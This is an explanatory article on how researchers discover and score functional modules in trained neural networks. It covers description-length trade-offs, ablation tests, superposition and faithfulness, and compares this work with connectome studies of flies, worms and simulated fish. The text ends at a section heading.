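# Finding functional modules in trained neural networks when no anatomy marks their boundaries

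## Functional modules, and how an explanation of a network is scored

A functional module is a part of a network that does one identifiable job and that researchers can study largely apart from the rest. Neuroscientists have long explained brains in terms of modules, such as a patch of cortex for recognising faces or a set of areas for language. A brain's anatomy, including its regions, cell types and wiring, suggests where one part ends and the next begins before anyone knows what either does. Large artificial neural networks have far fewer such clues, so researchers who want to explain one as a set of modules have to discover the boundaries as well as the jobs. They then need a way to tell a good division from a bad one.

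An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones. Its smallest piece is the unit, which computes one number, called its activation. The unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and making small changes to all of them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. The trained weights do the task, but training leaves no record of how they do it.

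Language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Most of them alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so the calculation at "it" can use information from "the dog" a few words earlier. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately, with thousands of units of the kind just described. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six such models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The models range from 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

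A network's layers and heads reflect its builder's choices, though they are a natural first guess at its modules. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that these architectural boundaries may not match intelligible pieces of computation, since one piece can spread across several layers.

### Wiring and jobs

Modularity can be structural or functional, and the two are easily confused. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a modular system as one with strong connections inside each subsystem and weak connections between subsystems. It adds that the modules in a typical modular system are also specialised and largely autonomous. Structural modularity refers to the pattern of connections, while functional modularity means that each group of units does one job.

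A group can have the wiring without the job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a toy network to see how often the two go together. It had two groups of 25 units, with dense connections inside each group and only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each group received the image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but in such a way that the groups needed to exchange little more than a single bit, namely whether the digits were both odd or both even. For this layout the standard measure of structural modularity is

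Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0, when every possible cross-connection exists, to 0.5, when none does. A value above 0.4 counts as very modular, and here it means that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist. Even then the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum, and it did so on all three of the measures that Béna and Goodman used, one of which was the loss of performance after they masked a group. The network is tiny and the task artificial, so the result is no guide to how often wiring and function part company in large models. It is enough to show that a researcher cannot read the jobs off the wiring.

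Béna and Goodman take four criteria for a functional module from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module carries out a sub-function of some larger function, it responds only to certain kinds of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has limited access to information held elsewhere. Parts of real networks will meet these criteria to varying degrees.

A decomposition is a division of a whole network into parts, with a rule for how the parts combine. In Salatiello's notation a model f with input x is modular if

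f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)),

where each m is a module and φ is the rule. Any network at all satisfies this with M = 1, the whole network being its own only module. The definition therefore admits every candidate, trivial ones included, and the work of choosing between them falls to some kind of score.

### Two quantities and an exchange rate

The usual scores trade off accuracy, which is how well an explanation predicts the network's activity or output, against complexity, which is the explanation's length. For example, a complete list of the weights predicts everything the network does but explains nothing to a human reader. The explanation "it continues the text" is short, but it leaves nearly all of the behaviour unpredicted.

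The two can be weighed against each other if both are measured in bits, as information theory allows. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the simplest form of the principle, which is to pick the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D given the hypothesis. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line needs few coefficients but misses most of the points, so the list of corrections is long. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can always pass through all n points with no corrections, but its coefficients take up many bits and mostly record noise. A polynomial of intermediate degree gives the smallest total.

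To measure errors in bits, take the probability P that the hypothesis gave to the actual outcome; encoding that outcome takes −log₂ P bits. An outcome predicted with certainty takes zero bits, one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

Gauderis and colleagues apply the same sum to networks. The data are now the network's own behaviour, and the hypothesis is somebody's explanation of it:

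total = L(explanation) + L(errors given the explanation).

This is a two-part code, and the total is the explanation's description length. Many methods use a slightly more general form,

score = errors + λ × L(explanation),

in which the second term is a complexity penalty. The number λ is an exchange rate. It fixes how many extra bits of error a researcher will accept to shorten the explanation by one bit, and at λ = 1 the score is the two-part code again.

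An invented example shows how much depends on λ. A layer has 8 units, and each unit sends a connection to every unit in the layer, including itself. Each of the 64 weights takes 8 bits to write down. The layer can be described as one group, as two blocks of four with no connections between them, or as eight separate units that each connect only to themselves. The two shorter descriptions leave out connections, so they predict the layer's activity less well. They also need a few bits to record which block each unit belongs to, one bit per unit for two blocks and three bits per unit for eight.

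| Description of the layer | Weights (bits) | Membership (bits) | Explanation (bits) | Errors (bits) | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 512 | 0 | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| Two blocks of four | 256 | 8 | 264 | 100 | 364 |
| Eight single units | 64 | 24 | 88 | 600 | 688 |

At λ = 1, the two blocks score clearly best. Going from one group to two blocks saves 248 bits of explanation but adds 100 bits of error, so it improves the score only when λ is above 100/248, or about 0.40. Splitting the two blocks into single units saves another 176 bits of explanation but adds 500 bits of error, so it improves the score only when λ is above 500/176, or about 2.84. The choice of penalty therefore determines whether the same eight units count as one module, two or eight, even though the layer is unchanged.

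Some divisions are still worse than others at every value of λ. For example, sorting the units into the wrong two blocks gives an explanation that is also 264 bits long but leaves, say, 400 bits of error, which is more than the right two blocks leave. The accuracy-complexity frontier is the set of explanations that can't be made more accurate without becoming more complex. The three rows of the table are on this frontier, but the wrong split is not.

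The penalised form can also miss explanations that are on the frontier. Four pairs of units would take 144 bits (16 connections at 8 bits, plus two bits per unit for membership). If they leave 500 bits of error, they are on the frontier too, because no explanation as short leaves less error. But a researcher who only varies λ would never find them, because two blocks score better whenever λ is below about 3.33, single units score better whenever it is above about 1.79, and together those ranges cover every value. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the loss of faithfulness and then look for the least complex explanation within it, which in this example would find the pairs once the limit reached 500 bits. They can keep the two terms separate because the network, unlike noisy experimental data, is available in full.

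The number of bits also depends on the code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another. For neural networks, the first difficulty is choosing the precision of the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice itself affects the trade-off. If 3 bits per weight were enough in the example and the errors stayed the same, one group would take 192 bits in total and two blocks 204, so one group would score better at λ = 1. All of this assumes that weights are the right thing to count, which researchers dispute.

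### Switching parts off

A division that scores well is only a candidate. Researchers can test whether a part does the job the explanation assigns to it by ablation, which means switching off or replacing the part to see what changes. If setting one block of the eight-unit layer to zero leaves the network unable to add but still able to spell, that block was involved in adding.

A unit's activation may never be zero in normal use, so instead of setting it to zero, researchers sometimes replace it with the unit's average activation or its activation on a different input. Han and colleagues mostly used activations from a different input. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and replaced activations from one problem with activations from the other.

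A single ablation is weak evidence because adding may be more fragile than spelling, in which case damage anywhere would hurt it first. In a double dissociation, ablating block A impairs adding but not spelling, and ablating block B impairs spelling but not adding. Fragility alone cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists developed this argument by studying patients, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

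Han and colleagues found the pattern in large language models. For each of 46 tasks, they ranked the MLP units by estimated influence on the answer, took the top 0.1%, and ablated those units while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains. Ablating the units for language tasks reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else. For formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and code, the drops were 32.0% inside the domain and 3.0% outside it. The difference was smaller for social reasoning, with drops of 7.9% and 2.0%.

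Finer functions are harder to separate cleanly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model retell Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, with the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia or the fluent but irrelevant speech of Wernicke's aphasia. The search reached its target in 38 of 42 settings, so focal damage does produce specific breakdowns, but the sets of heads for the two conditions overlapped substantially. Grammar and coherence may be harder to separate than language and arithmetic, or heads may be the wrong parts to remove. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

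A double dissociation does not prove that a network has modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* draws on an older literature in which double dissociations emerge in distributed networks that have no separable components in any strong sense. The test establishes that two interventions have opposite selective effects. Modules are one explanation for this, and usually the first to consider.

The test can also miss modules that exist. The activations of a layer with D units form a point in a D-dimensional space, and a job may depend on a direction in that space instead of on any set of units. With two units, one job might depend on the sum of their activations and another on the difference. Ablating either unit then harms both jobs, even though the jobs are perfectly separate.

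Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such cases in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves as the eight-unit layer does. They compared the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the unrelated task of reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. In networks whose units use tanh, a smooth function that flattens out at −1 and 1, ablating sets of units gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for better sets raised it only to 0.08. When they first rotated the space and then ablated groups of directions, the score was 0.37, and with a more flexible linear map it was 0.47. Networks that used softplus instead of tanh scored 0.59 on sets of units, without any rotation. So when a test finds no modules, the reason may only be that it grouped the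 wrong things, such as units instead of directions.

### More features than units

A feature is a direction in a network's activity that represents one property of the input or planned output, such as the text being a recipe or mentioning rain. If all features were at right angles to each other, a layer of n units could hold at most n of them. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so features share units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes how a layer of dimension n may represent "many more than n features".

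*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one unit represents two features. The recipe feature pushes the unit's activation to +1, the rain feature pushes it to −1, and zero means neither is present. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation is again zero. If each feature appears independently in one text in a hundred, both appear together in one text in ten thousand, so rarer features can share a unit with fewer errors. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers nearly everything, whereas the best purely linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

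With more dimensions, the arrangements become more elaborate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes five features in a plane whose directions form a regular pentagon. When two neighbours are both active at full strength, a reading of one returns 1.31 instead of 1 because the other interferes. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

A unit can respond to several things without superposition. In the sum-and-difference case above, both units respond to both jobs, but the jobs' directions are at right angles, so a rotation separates them completely. Under superposition the directions overlap, and no rotation can fully separate them. This makes modules harder to find, because every boundary around units puts the recipe and the rain in the same part, and ablating the unit they share removes both.

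### Matching outputs is not enough

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation a network performs, not only its outputs. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers without a mistake. It might store all 8,100 sums in a table, or it might use the school method of adding the ones, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. Both explanations predict every output correctly, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them.

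Ablation might show whether a network adds by carrying or by looking up sums in a stored table. If it carries, there should be some part whose removal causes errors on 86 + 15, which needs a carry, but not on 82 + 15, which doesn't. If it uses a table, removing a part should cause errors on various unrelated sums.

A complexity penalty does not solve this problem and can even mislead. The school method is much shorter to write down than the table, so it scores better under a two-part code whose only data are outputs, even when the network uses a table. The remedy is to penalise errors about the network's internal steps as well. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where only the outputs have to agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps have to agree too. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part does,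 within a set tolerance. Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard for the strongest claims on their scale of claims about features. The account should predict how changes it was not fitted to will affect both the network's internals and its behaviour. Replacing a layer with a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour does not meet that standard.

Pushing for shorter explanations may make them less faithful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a stronger sparsity penalty, which favours fewer active features, can make the features look cleaner while discarding information that a faithful explanation needs.

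There are five main views on what the parts of a network should be. Some researchers look for groups of units that connect densely or tend to be active together. Others think the single unit is already the right part. A third view is that the parts are learned features and circuits, where a circuit is a subset of parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the network's weights into components that sum to the original weights and are each needed only on some inputs. Finally, some researchers doubt that ordinary training produces usable modules and would change the training so that it does.

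## What anatomy supplies in brains, and what it leaves open

Neuroscientists begin their search for modules with parts they can see. Brain tissue looks different from place to place, neurons come in recognisable shapes, and an electron microscope shows which neuron connects to which.

### Regions, cell types and wiring

Brain regions are the coarsest candidates for functional modules. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into areas by the arrangement of its cells. Later researchers often expected each area to have its own function, but Béna and Goodman recount that Brodmann himself thought only very elementary functions could be located entirely in one place.

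Brain regions give a researcher a place to start, but they may not narrow the search much. In *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, Yin and Cardona (2026) studied how the fruit fly's lateral horn, which handles innate responses to smells, influences its central complex, which handles navigation. They selected 42 neuron types in the lateral horn and 93 in the central complex. Including all the types on the short routes between them brought the network to 1,047 types.

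Cell types help more. Researchers sort neurons into types by developmental origin, shape and connections, then treat the members of a type as copies of each other. In the fruit fly, this groups about 140,000 neurons into about 9,000 types. The number of possible connections falls even more sharply, from about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons to 81 million ordered pairs of types. Fly researchers can also use genetic tools to stimulate particular types, so they can test a description written in terms of types.

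Flyvis, a simulation of the fly's visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues released in 2024, shows how much shorter a model can become. According to *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), the simulation has about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections, but only 64 types of neuron. All the connections from one type to another share a single adjustable strength, which leaves 604 strengths to set. Another 130 parameters cover response speeds and resting activity, for a total of 734. The wiring map takes far more bits to describe than these parameters do, but the modeller can copy it from a connectome instead of discovering it.

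A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It rules out some explanations, because a signal can't cross a synapse that isn't there, but it leaves many open. Yin and Cardona note that synapses link about 80% of the fly's cell types within five steps, so most types could in principle influence most others.

### A small circuit fitted to many neurons

Researchers can also shorten a description without using anatomy. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) start from recorded activity and look for a small circuit that could have produced it. Single neurons in areas such as the prefrontal cortex respond to several things at once, which is the same difficulty that direction-based modules raise in artificial networks.

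Langdon and Engel assume that the activity y of many neurons is a mixture of the activity x of a few nodes:

y = Qx.

Q has one row for each neuron and one column for each node, and its columns are at right angles to each other. The nodes influence each other over time:

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u).

The input to the task is u, w_in carries it to the nodes, w_rec holds the connections between nodes, and f is the ReLU. The −x term makes a node's activity fade when nothing drives it. A last set of weights, w_out, computes the choice from the nodes' activity. Fitting the model means adjusting Q and the three sets of weights to jointly reduce the errors in the neurons' activity and in the choice. A fixed number of nodes, instead of a penalty, limits the model's complexity.

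They first tried the method on an artificial network of 50 units. The network received a stimulus that was red or green and moved left or right, along with a cue indicating whether to report colour or motion. The small circuit had eight nodes, two each for the cue, colour, motion and choice, and accounted for 96% of the variance in the units' activity on test data. It had 64 connections, compared with a possible 2,500 in the network, although Q added 400 numbers. Its connections could also be interpreted. Each cue node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature, so colour had little effect on the choice when the task was to report motion.

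An artificial network has the advantage that its weights are available for checking. If the small circuit is really there, the network's own connections W_rec should reproduce it when viewed along the eight directions in Q:

QᵀW_recQ = w_rec.

Langdon and Engel fitted their circuit only to activity and behaviour, not to the large network's weights, yet the two sets of weights correlated at 0.89. They then weakened the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes in the fitted circuit and made the corresponding change in the large network. Both networks began to respond to colour when they should have reported motion.

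They also trained a decoder to read the direction of motion from the units' activity. It found a direction in activity space along which motion was just as visible when it was irrelevant, which seems to contradict the small circuit. But pushing the network's activity along the decoder's direction barely changed its choices, while pushing it along the circuit's motion direction changed them. A researcher may therefore be able to decode information that has little to do with the network's behaviour.

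The evidence from real brains is weaker. Langdon and Engel fitted the model to 727 and 574 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys doing the same task, and again found inhibition of the irrelevant feature. However, the directions in Q held only 11% and 7% of the variance in the neurons' activity, so the circuit explains little of that activity. They also couldn't alter connections in the monkeys, so they looked at mistakes instead and found that the irrelevant feature was less suppressed on trials where the monkey chose wrongly, as the circuit predicts.

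### Accurate predictions from the wrong connections

A model can predict neural activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) shows this with a simulated zebrafish larva, whose true circuit is known because the larva is a program.

The simulated fish swims in response to moving stripes. Its circuit has 36 units: 8 that receive motion signals from the eyes, 24 that combine the signals from both eyes, and 4 that command swimming. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded the units' activity under four patterns of motion, used three for training and testing, and held out the fourth. A language model then wrote and repeatedly revised programs to predict the units' activity. The search favoured programs with the smallest errors on further data from the first three patterns.

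In a second search, the language model also received information about which units connect to which, but not about how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit.

| Models | Error, familiar patterns | Error, new pattern | Error in connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without wiring | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| Best with wiring | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Median of top 50 without wiring | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
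| Median of top 50 with wiring | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.14 is large, and it is nearly 3,000 times the same model's error on familiar patterns. The median for its search shows that this model was unusually bad, but even the median is about 28 times higher than with wiring. The error in connections is large throughout the search without wiring. The best model from that search predicted the 24 middle units largely from their own recent activity, through connections that don't exist in the fish, when it should have used the signals from the eyes.

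The wiring between the first two groups of units is a table of 24 by 8 yes-or-no entries, which takes at most 192 bits to write down. That is very little information for such a large gain, but the gain can't all be credited to the wiring, because the second search also received hints about the order of the stages and the meaning of the inputs. The simulation also records every neuron, which no real recording can do.

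In one control experiment, Lueckmann and colleagues used the fish's true circuit to predict neural activity, but withheld the input from the eyes. The circuit did worse than a crude baseline that predicted the average of past activity, because it falls quiet without input. A benchmark that leaves out the stimulus would therefore rank the true circuit below that baseline.

### How much of a connectome a behaviour needs

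With a full wiring diagram in a simulator, researchers can delete neurons and see whether a behaviour survives. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, argue that the result should be a curve and not a single minimal circuit. They define

C*(ε, ρ) is the smallest number of neurons that can be kept with an average performance loss of at most ε and a share of failed runs of at most ρ.

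This is an accuracy-complexity frontier, with complexity measured by the number of neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues set deleted neurons to zero. They never delete the interface, their name for the neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons whose activity they measure. Otherwise, a search could simplify the network by removing the neurons that define the task.

Mahdavi and colleagues' first test used a simulated walking circuit of 4,604 neurons, in which stimulating one neuron produces a rhythm in 144 motor neurons. Pugliese and colleagues had already published a reduced version with 148 neurons, about 3% of the network. The stimulated neuron and the motor neurons account for 145 of these, so only three of the 4,459 neurons that could have been deleted remain. These three interneurons are enough to produce the rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed this on 32 new draws of the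 simulator's parameters. The rhythm survived in all 32, with an average loss of 0.017, and deleting any one of the three interneurons abolished it in all 32.

Each of these interneurons has a partner of the same cell type on the other side of the body. Swapping one for its partner destroyed the rhythm just as deletion did. This may be because the stimulus is also one-sided, but the result shows the risk of treating neurons of one type as interchangeable.

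The set also depends on how strict the researcher is and on the task. Adding a fourth interneuron cuts the loss to 0.0004. Relaxing the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 lets different sets of 148 and 149 neurons pass as well. In a separate pair of searches, Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the definition of success, from a strong average rhythm to a rhythm in enough separate motor neurons. The best sets they found had ten interneurons for the first definition and four for the second, with only three in common.

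They then simulated the entire nervous system of a male fly, with 176,422 neurons and about 25.9 million connections. The task was to preserve how the motor neurons respond to sensory stimulation. The interface alone contains 18,752 sensory and motor neurons.

| Neurons kept | Kept beyond the interface | Average loss | Average loss after deleting as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113,578 | 94,826 | 0.007 | 0.727 |
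| 88,435 | 69,683 | 0.082 | 0.767 |
| 22,177 | 3,425 | 0.384 | 0.743 |
| 18,845 | 93 | 0.462 | 0.746 |
| 18,752 | 0 | 0.746 | |

About 40% of the neurons outside the interface can be removed with almost no increase in loss, if they are chosen by the search. A set of only 93 well-chosen neurons lowers the loss from 0.746 to 0.462, but still reproduces the full response poorly.

The last row matters because any claim that a small part of a network is sufficient needs to be compared with what the interface does alone. In a smaller simulation of the nerve cord, the interface alone reproduced 95% of the response, so a search there could delete every other neuron and report a large reduction without having found anything. The sizes are also only the best that the search found, in simulators whose dynamics the researchers had to assume.

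### Wired groups and working groups

Knowing every connection in a system doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard data analysis methods to a microprocessor, whose logic engineers know in full. According to Lueckmann and colleagues' summary, such methods can fail to recover that logic. Neither missing data nor ignorance of the right answer can explain the failure, though the methods may do better on brains, which differ from chips in many ways.

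The roundworm *C. elegans* offers a more direct test of whether wiring marks out modules. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its synapses since 1986. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared two maps of the same 188 neurons in the worm's head. The first map contains 3,250 wired connections. The second contains 1,151 signalling connections, which researchers had found by stimulating neurons one at a time with light and recording which others responded.

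Dvali and colleagues ran the same grouping algorithm on both maps. It divided the wiring into 20 groups and the signalling into 6. The signalling groups mostly weren't made up of whole wiring groups, as they would be if the boundaries agreed. The adjusted Rand score, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.105. Agreement was worse when the algorithm was forced to find the same number of groups in both maps, with scores of 0.002 for 6 groups and 0.014 for 20.

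The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Fifteen of the 17 neurons in one signalling group also belong to the pharynx's wired group, which has 20 neurons. Only two synaptic connections link the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system. This resembles Béna and Goodman's toy network, where the two groups specialised strongly only when there were almost no connections between them.

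Signals can cross wired boundaries through a chain of neurons or through peptides, which can drift from one neuron to another without a synapse between them. Some synapses may also do nothing most of the time. The wiring still helps predict responses, however. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a companion study in which the same laboratory trained a model to predict the worm's responses using only the real connections. The model predicted responses even between neurons that share no synapse, and versions with scrambled or unrestricted wiring did poorly. So a connectome can be a good constraint on a model of the worm even if it is a poor guide to where the worm's modules begin and end.

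Béna and Goodman's other experiments suggest when anatomical and functional divisions should coincide. The groups in their network specialised less when the two digits it was shown usually matched, since recognising one digit was often enough to know the other. When both groups could see both digits, they divided the work mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Separate input routes also increased specialisation. Brains have limited energy and space for neurons and synapses, and their senses arrive by separate routes, so they probably meet these conditions more often than an artificial network trained with no penalty on connections.

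Even then, the division of labour may not be fixed. In the toy network, each group's specialisation changed from moment to moment as the groups exchanged information, so a single label for each group would miss part of what it did.

### When the replacement does the work

Most of these studies learn what a part does by removing it, and the result can depend on what the researcher puts in its place. Dhawan's *FlyHack* is the clearest example. It uses flyvis, a set of 50 models with identical wiring that Lappalainen and colleagues trained separately to estimate motion in a film. Each model has 604 connections, and each connection represents all the synapses from one cell type to another. Dhawan took ten of the models and asked how few connections could reproduce a model's estimate of motion.

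The test used eight clips of moving stripes. A model with only the chosen connections intact passed a clip if its output direction was within 45° of the full model's, its response strength was within a factor of two of the full model's, and its activity didn't explode. Dhawan counted passing six of the eight clips as success. A greedy search chose the connections by repeatedly adding whichever one raised the score most, up to a limit of 60.

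Dhawan first set all the other connections to zero, and no greedy set succeeded in any of the ten models. Keeping the connections with the largest individual effects worked, but it took a median of 320 connections.

Then Dhawan replaced each removed connection with the average current it had carried in the intact model during the same clip. The greedy search now succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts (two per model), with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the photoreceptors to the neurons that feed the output. The other 13 could not carry visual signals to the output, so a successful search was not enough to identify a circuit for seeing motion.

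The replacement currents themselves carried information about the direction of motion. Suppose a connection carries an average current of 5 when the stripes move left and 1 when they move right. Replacing the current with its average for each clip removes every change within a clip, but the receiving neuron still gets 5 during the leftward clip and 1 during the rightward one. With about 600 connections replaced in this way, the few that remained needed to contribute very little to the answer.

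Taking the averages from other clips fixes the leak. For his main measurements of single connections, Dhawan used six clips whose stripes moved in different directions from the target. The leak is easy to miss in these measurements because replacing one connection leaks little. For ordinary moving stripes, averages from the same clip and from other clips agreed on about 16 of the 20 most important connections. Replacing nearly all the connections, however, leaks a great deal.

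Dhawan doesn't report a greedy search using the safer averages, so the size of the smallest real circuit remains unknown. Zeroing doesn't determine that size either, because cutting most of a network's input at once may push the rest into a state that never occurs in normal use. The evidence for the walking circuit is stronger on this point. Mahdavi and colleagues set deleted neurons to zero and showed that the interface alone fails, so leaked averages can't account for their three interneurons.

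A careless measure of success can produce the same illusion. When Dhawan required only that a set of connections retain at least 80% of the response to one clip, with no upper limit, the search found sets of two to eight connections. Removing most of the network had sometimes amplified a small response more than a thousandfold. These sets passed on at most two clips in the eight-clip test.

The choice of replacement also affects the shortcuts researchers use on larger networks, where testing every connection would take too long. They estimate each effect from gradients, which give the change in output for a tiny change in a connection. Dhawan compared such estimates with the true effects of all 604 replacements. Estimates designed for zeroing connections had an average rank correlation of only 0.126 with the effects of replacing them with the safer averages, while estimates designed for that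 replacement reached 0.872. Both identified the few most important connections well, so the mismatch mainly distorts the estimated sizes and order of the other effects.

Dhawan next used whole cell types as the parts and tested whether the fly's motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5, kept their preferred directions. Anatomists have traced a motion pathway that comprises 32 cell types in the simulation. Keeping only this pathway was enough to preserve the preferred directions in 4 of the 50 models. Random sets of the same size almost always scored zero, so the pathway was far from arbitrary. Yet a greedy search that started from 21 basic types found a sufficient set in only 25 models, usually after adding about seven types. Mi1 was in all 25 sets, but the sets otherwise differed.

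All 50 models have the same wiring and the same task, so neither is enough to determine the circuit. Artificial networks with no biological wiring have the same problem. The circuit's size also depends on whether its parts are cell types or connections. In six models, sets of four to nine added cell types corresponded to 71 to 164 added connections, of which Dhawan could discard all but 13 to 31. When he also required the neurons to respond at roughly their normal strength, only two of the six original sets passed.

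The influence of the wiring doesn't show in the models' behaviour either. Dhawan trained ordinary image-processing networks, with no fly wiring, on the same task. In some conditions, both kinds of network output backward motion when a pattern flipped its contrast at each step, an illusion that also affects flies. Neither reproduced the way flies turn in response to a stationary brightness gradient. The larger ordinary networks were also about as robust to small changes to the image as the fly-wired ones.

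### Functions written by a language model

Nobody has measured a function for most of the fly's 9,000 cell types. Yin and Cardona use a language model to propose functions for these types from the wiring and published research on other types. Their software started from 114 papers, followed citations, downloaded 1,966 relevant papers and extracted descriptions for 411 cell types. Lists that experts had compiled by hand brought the total to 488, or about 5% of the types.

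Yin and Cardona have used a language model to propose a function for each of the roughly 9,000 cell types. They give the model the type's direct inputs and outputs, each marked as excitatory or inhibitory, and its indirect links to the senses and to types with known functions. They also include short descriptions of what the known types do. They calculate the strength of an indirect link by multiplying the strengths along the path. If type A supplies 20% of the input to B, and B supplies 10% of the input to C, then A's influence on C along that path is 0.02. The model returns a proposed function, the situations in which it would apply, and the connections that support it.

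Their main check used the 488 types with known functions. The prompt always leaves out the known function of the type in question, so they could compare the proposal with the published description. They used a second language model to convert both texts into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. Proposals were closer to the description of the right type than to those of other types, but the median difference was only 0.088 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Across 488 types, that is clearly better than chance, but it is too small to show that any single proposal is correct.

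The language model's answers might also have come from its training data. Yin and Cardona replaced every cell type's name with a dummy name, and the scores hardly changed. When they restored the name of the type being described but removed the descriptions of its neighbours' functions, 77% of the scores fell. Most of the useful information therefore came from the prompt. Training data did seem to help with famous neurons. Given only the name T4a and anonymous wiring, the language model still described the neuron as a detector of motion in one direction. Its description of CB0499, an obscure neuron involved in feeding, was a vague "left-preferring decision gate" with no mention of food.

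A third check avoids the memory problem. On 21 June 2026, after the release of the language model, Coban, Harris and colleagues published experiments on a visual neuron called LoVPN. It responded more strongly to light after they removed the fly's antennae, which carry signals from other senses. LHPV6m1, a neuron that receives input from the antennae, connects directly to LoVPN, and silencing LHPV6m1 improved visual learning. Yin and Cardona had generated their proposal the day before. It described LoVPN as a detector of visual objects that works when other senses are quiet, and named LHPV6m1 as one of the neurons that inhibit it. The match is impressive, but it is the only one Yin and Cardona could find to test.

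Yin and Cardona acknowledge that similar wording may not mean the same function, since two descriptions can resemble each other just because both mention a hungry fly and the smell of food. In their prompts for whole circuits, they also ask for predictions that a laboratory could test, including which cell to silence and what should change. They have not yet tested these predictions in flies.

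## The view that modules are groups of units that connect or act together

The weights of an artificial network specify all its connections, so researchers can map them without an electron microscope. Network scientists have methods for dividing such a map into groups, and neuroscientists use these methods on brains. Some researchers think the same methods can find the modules of a trained network.

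These methods need no prior guess about what any part does, so they could find modules that nobody had thought to look for. They have also had some success in brains. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, cite earlier findings that brain regions with correlated activity also tend to activate together during tasks. Correlated groups appear even in the fetal brain, where they correspond to areas that later support vision, movement and language.

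Han and colleagues argue that a system with several jobs to do at once benefits from keeping them separate, which is a reason to expect modules in both brains and language models. If two calculations share units, their signals can interfere, and training that improves one can make the other worse. Brains have a further reason to specialise because their energy is limited, but standard language model training doesn't penalise active units. If modules still form in language models, the need to avoid interference may be enough to produce them.

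The practical benefit would be large. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) points out that an engineer could study each module separately and then combine the results to understand the whole system.

### Turning a network into a graph

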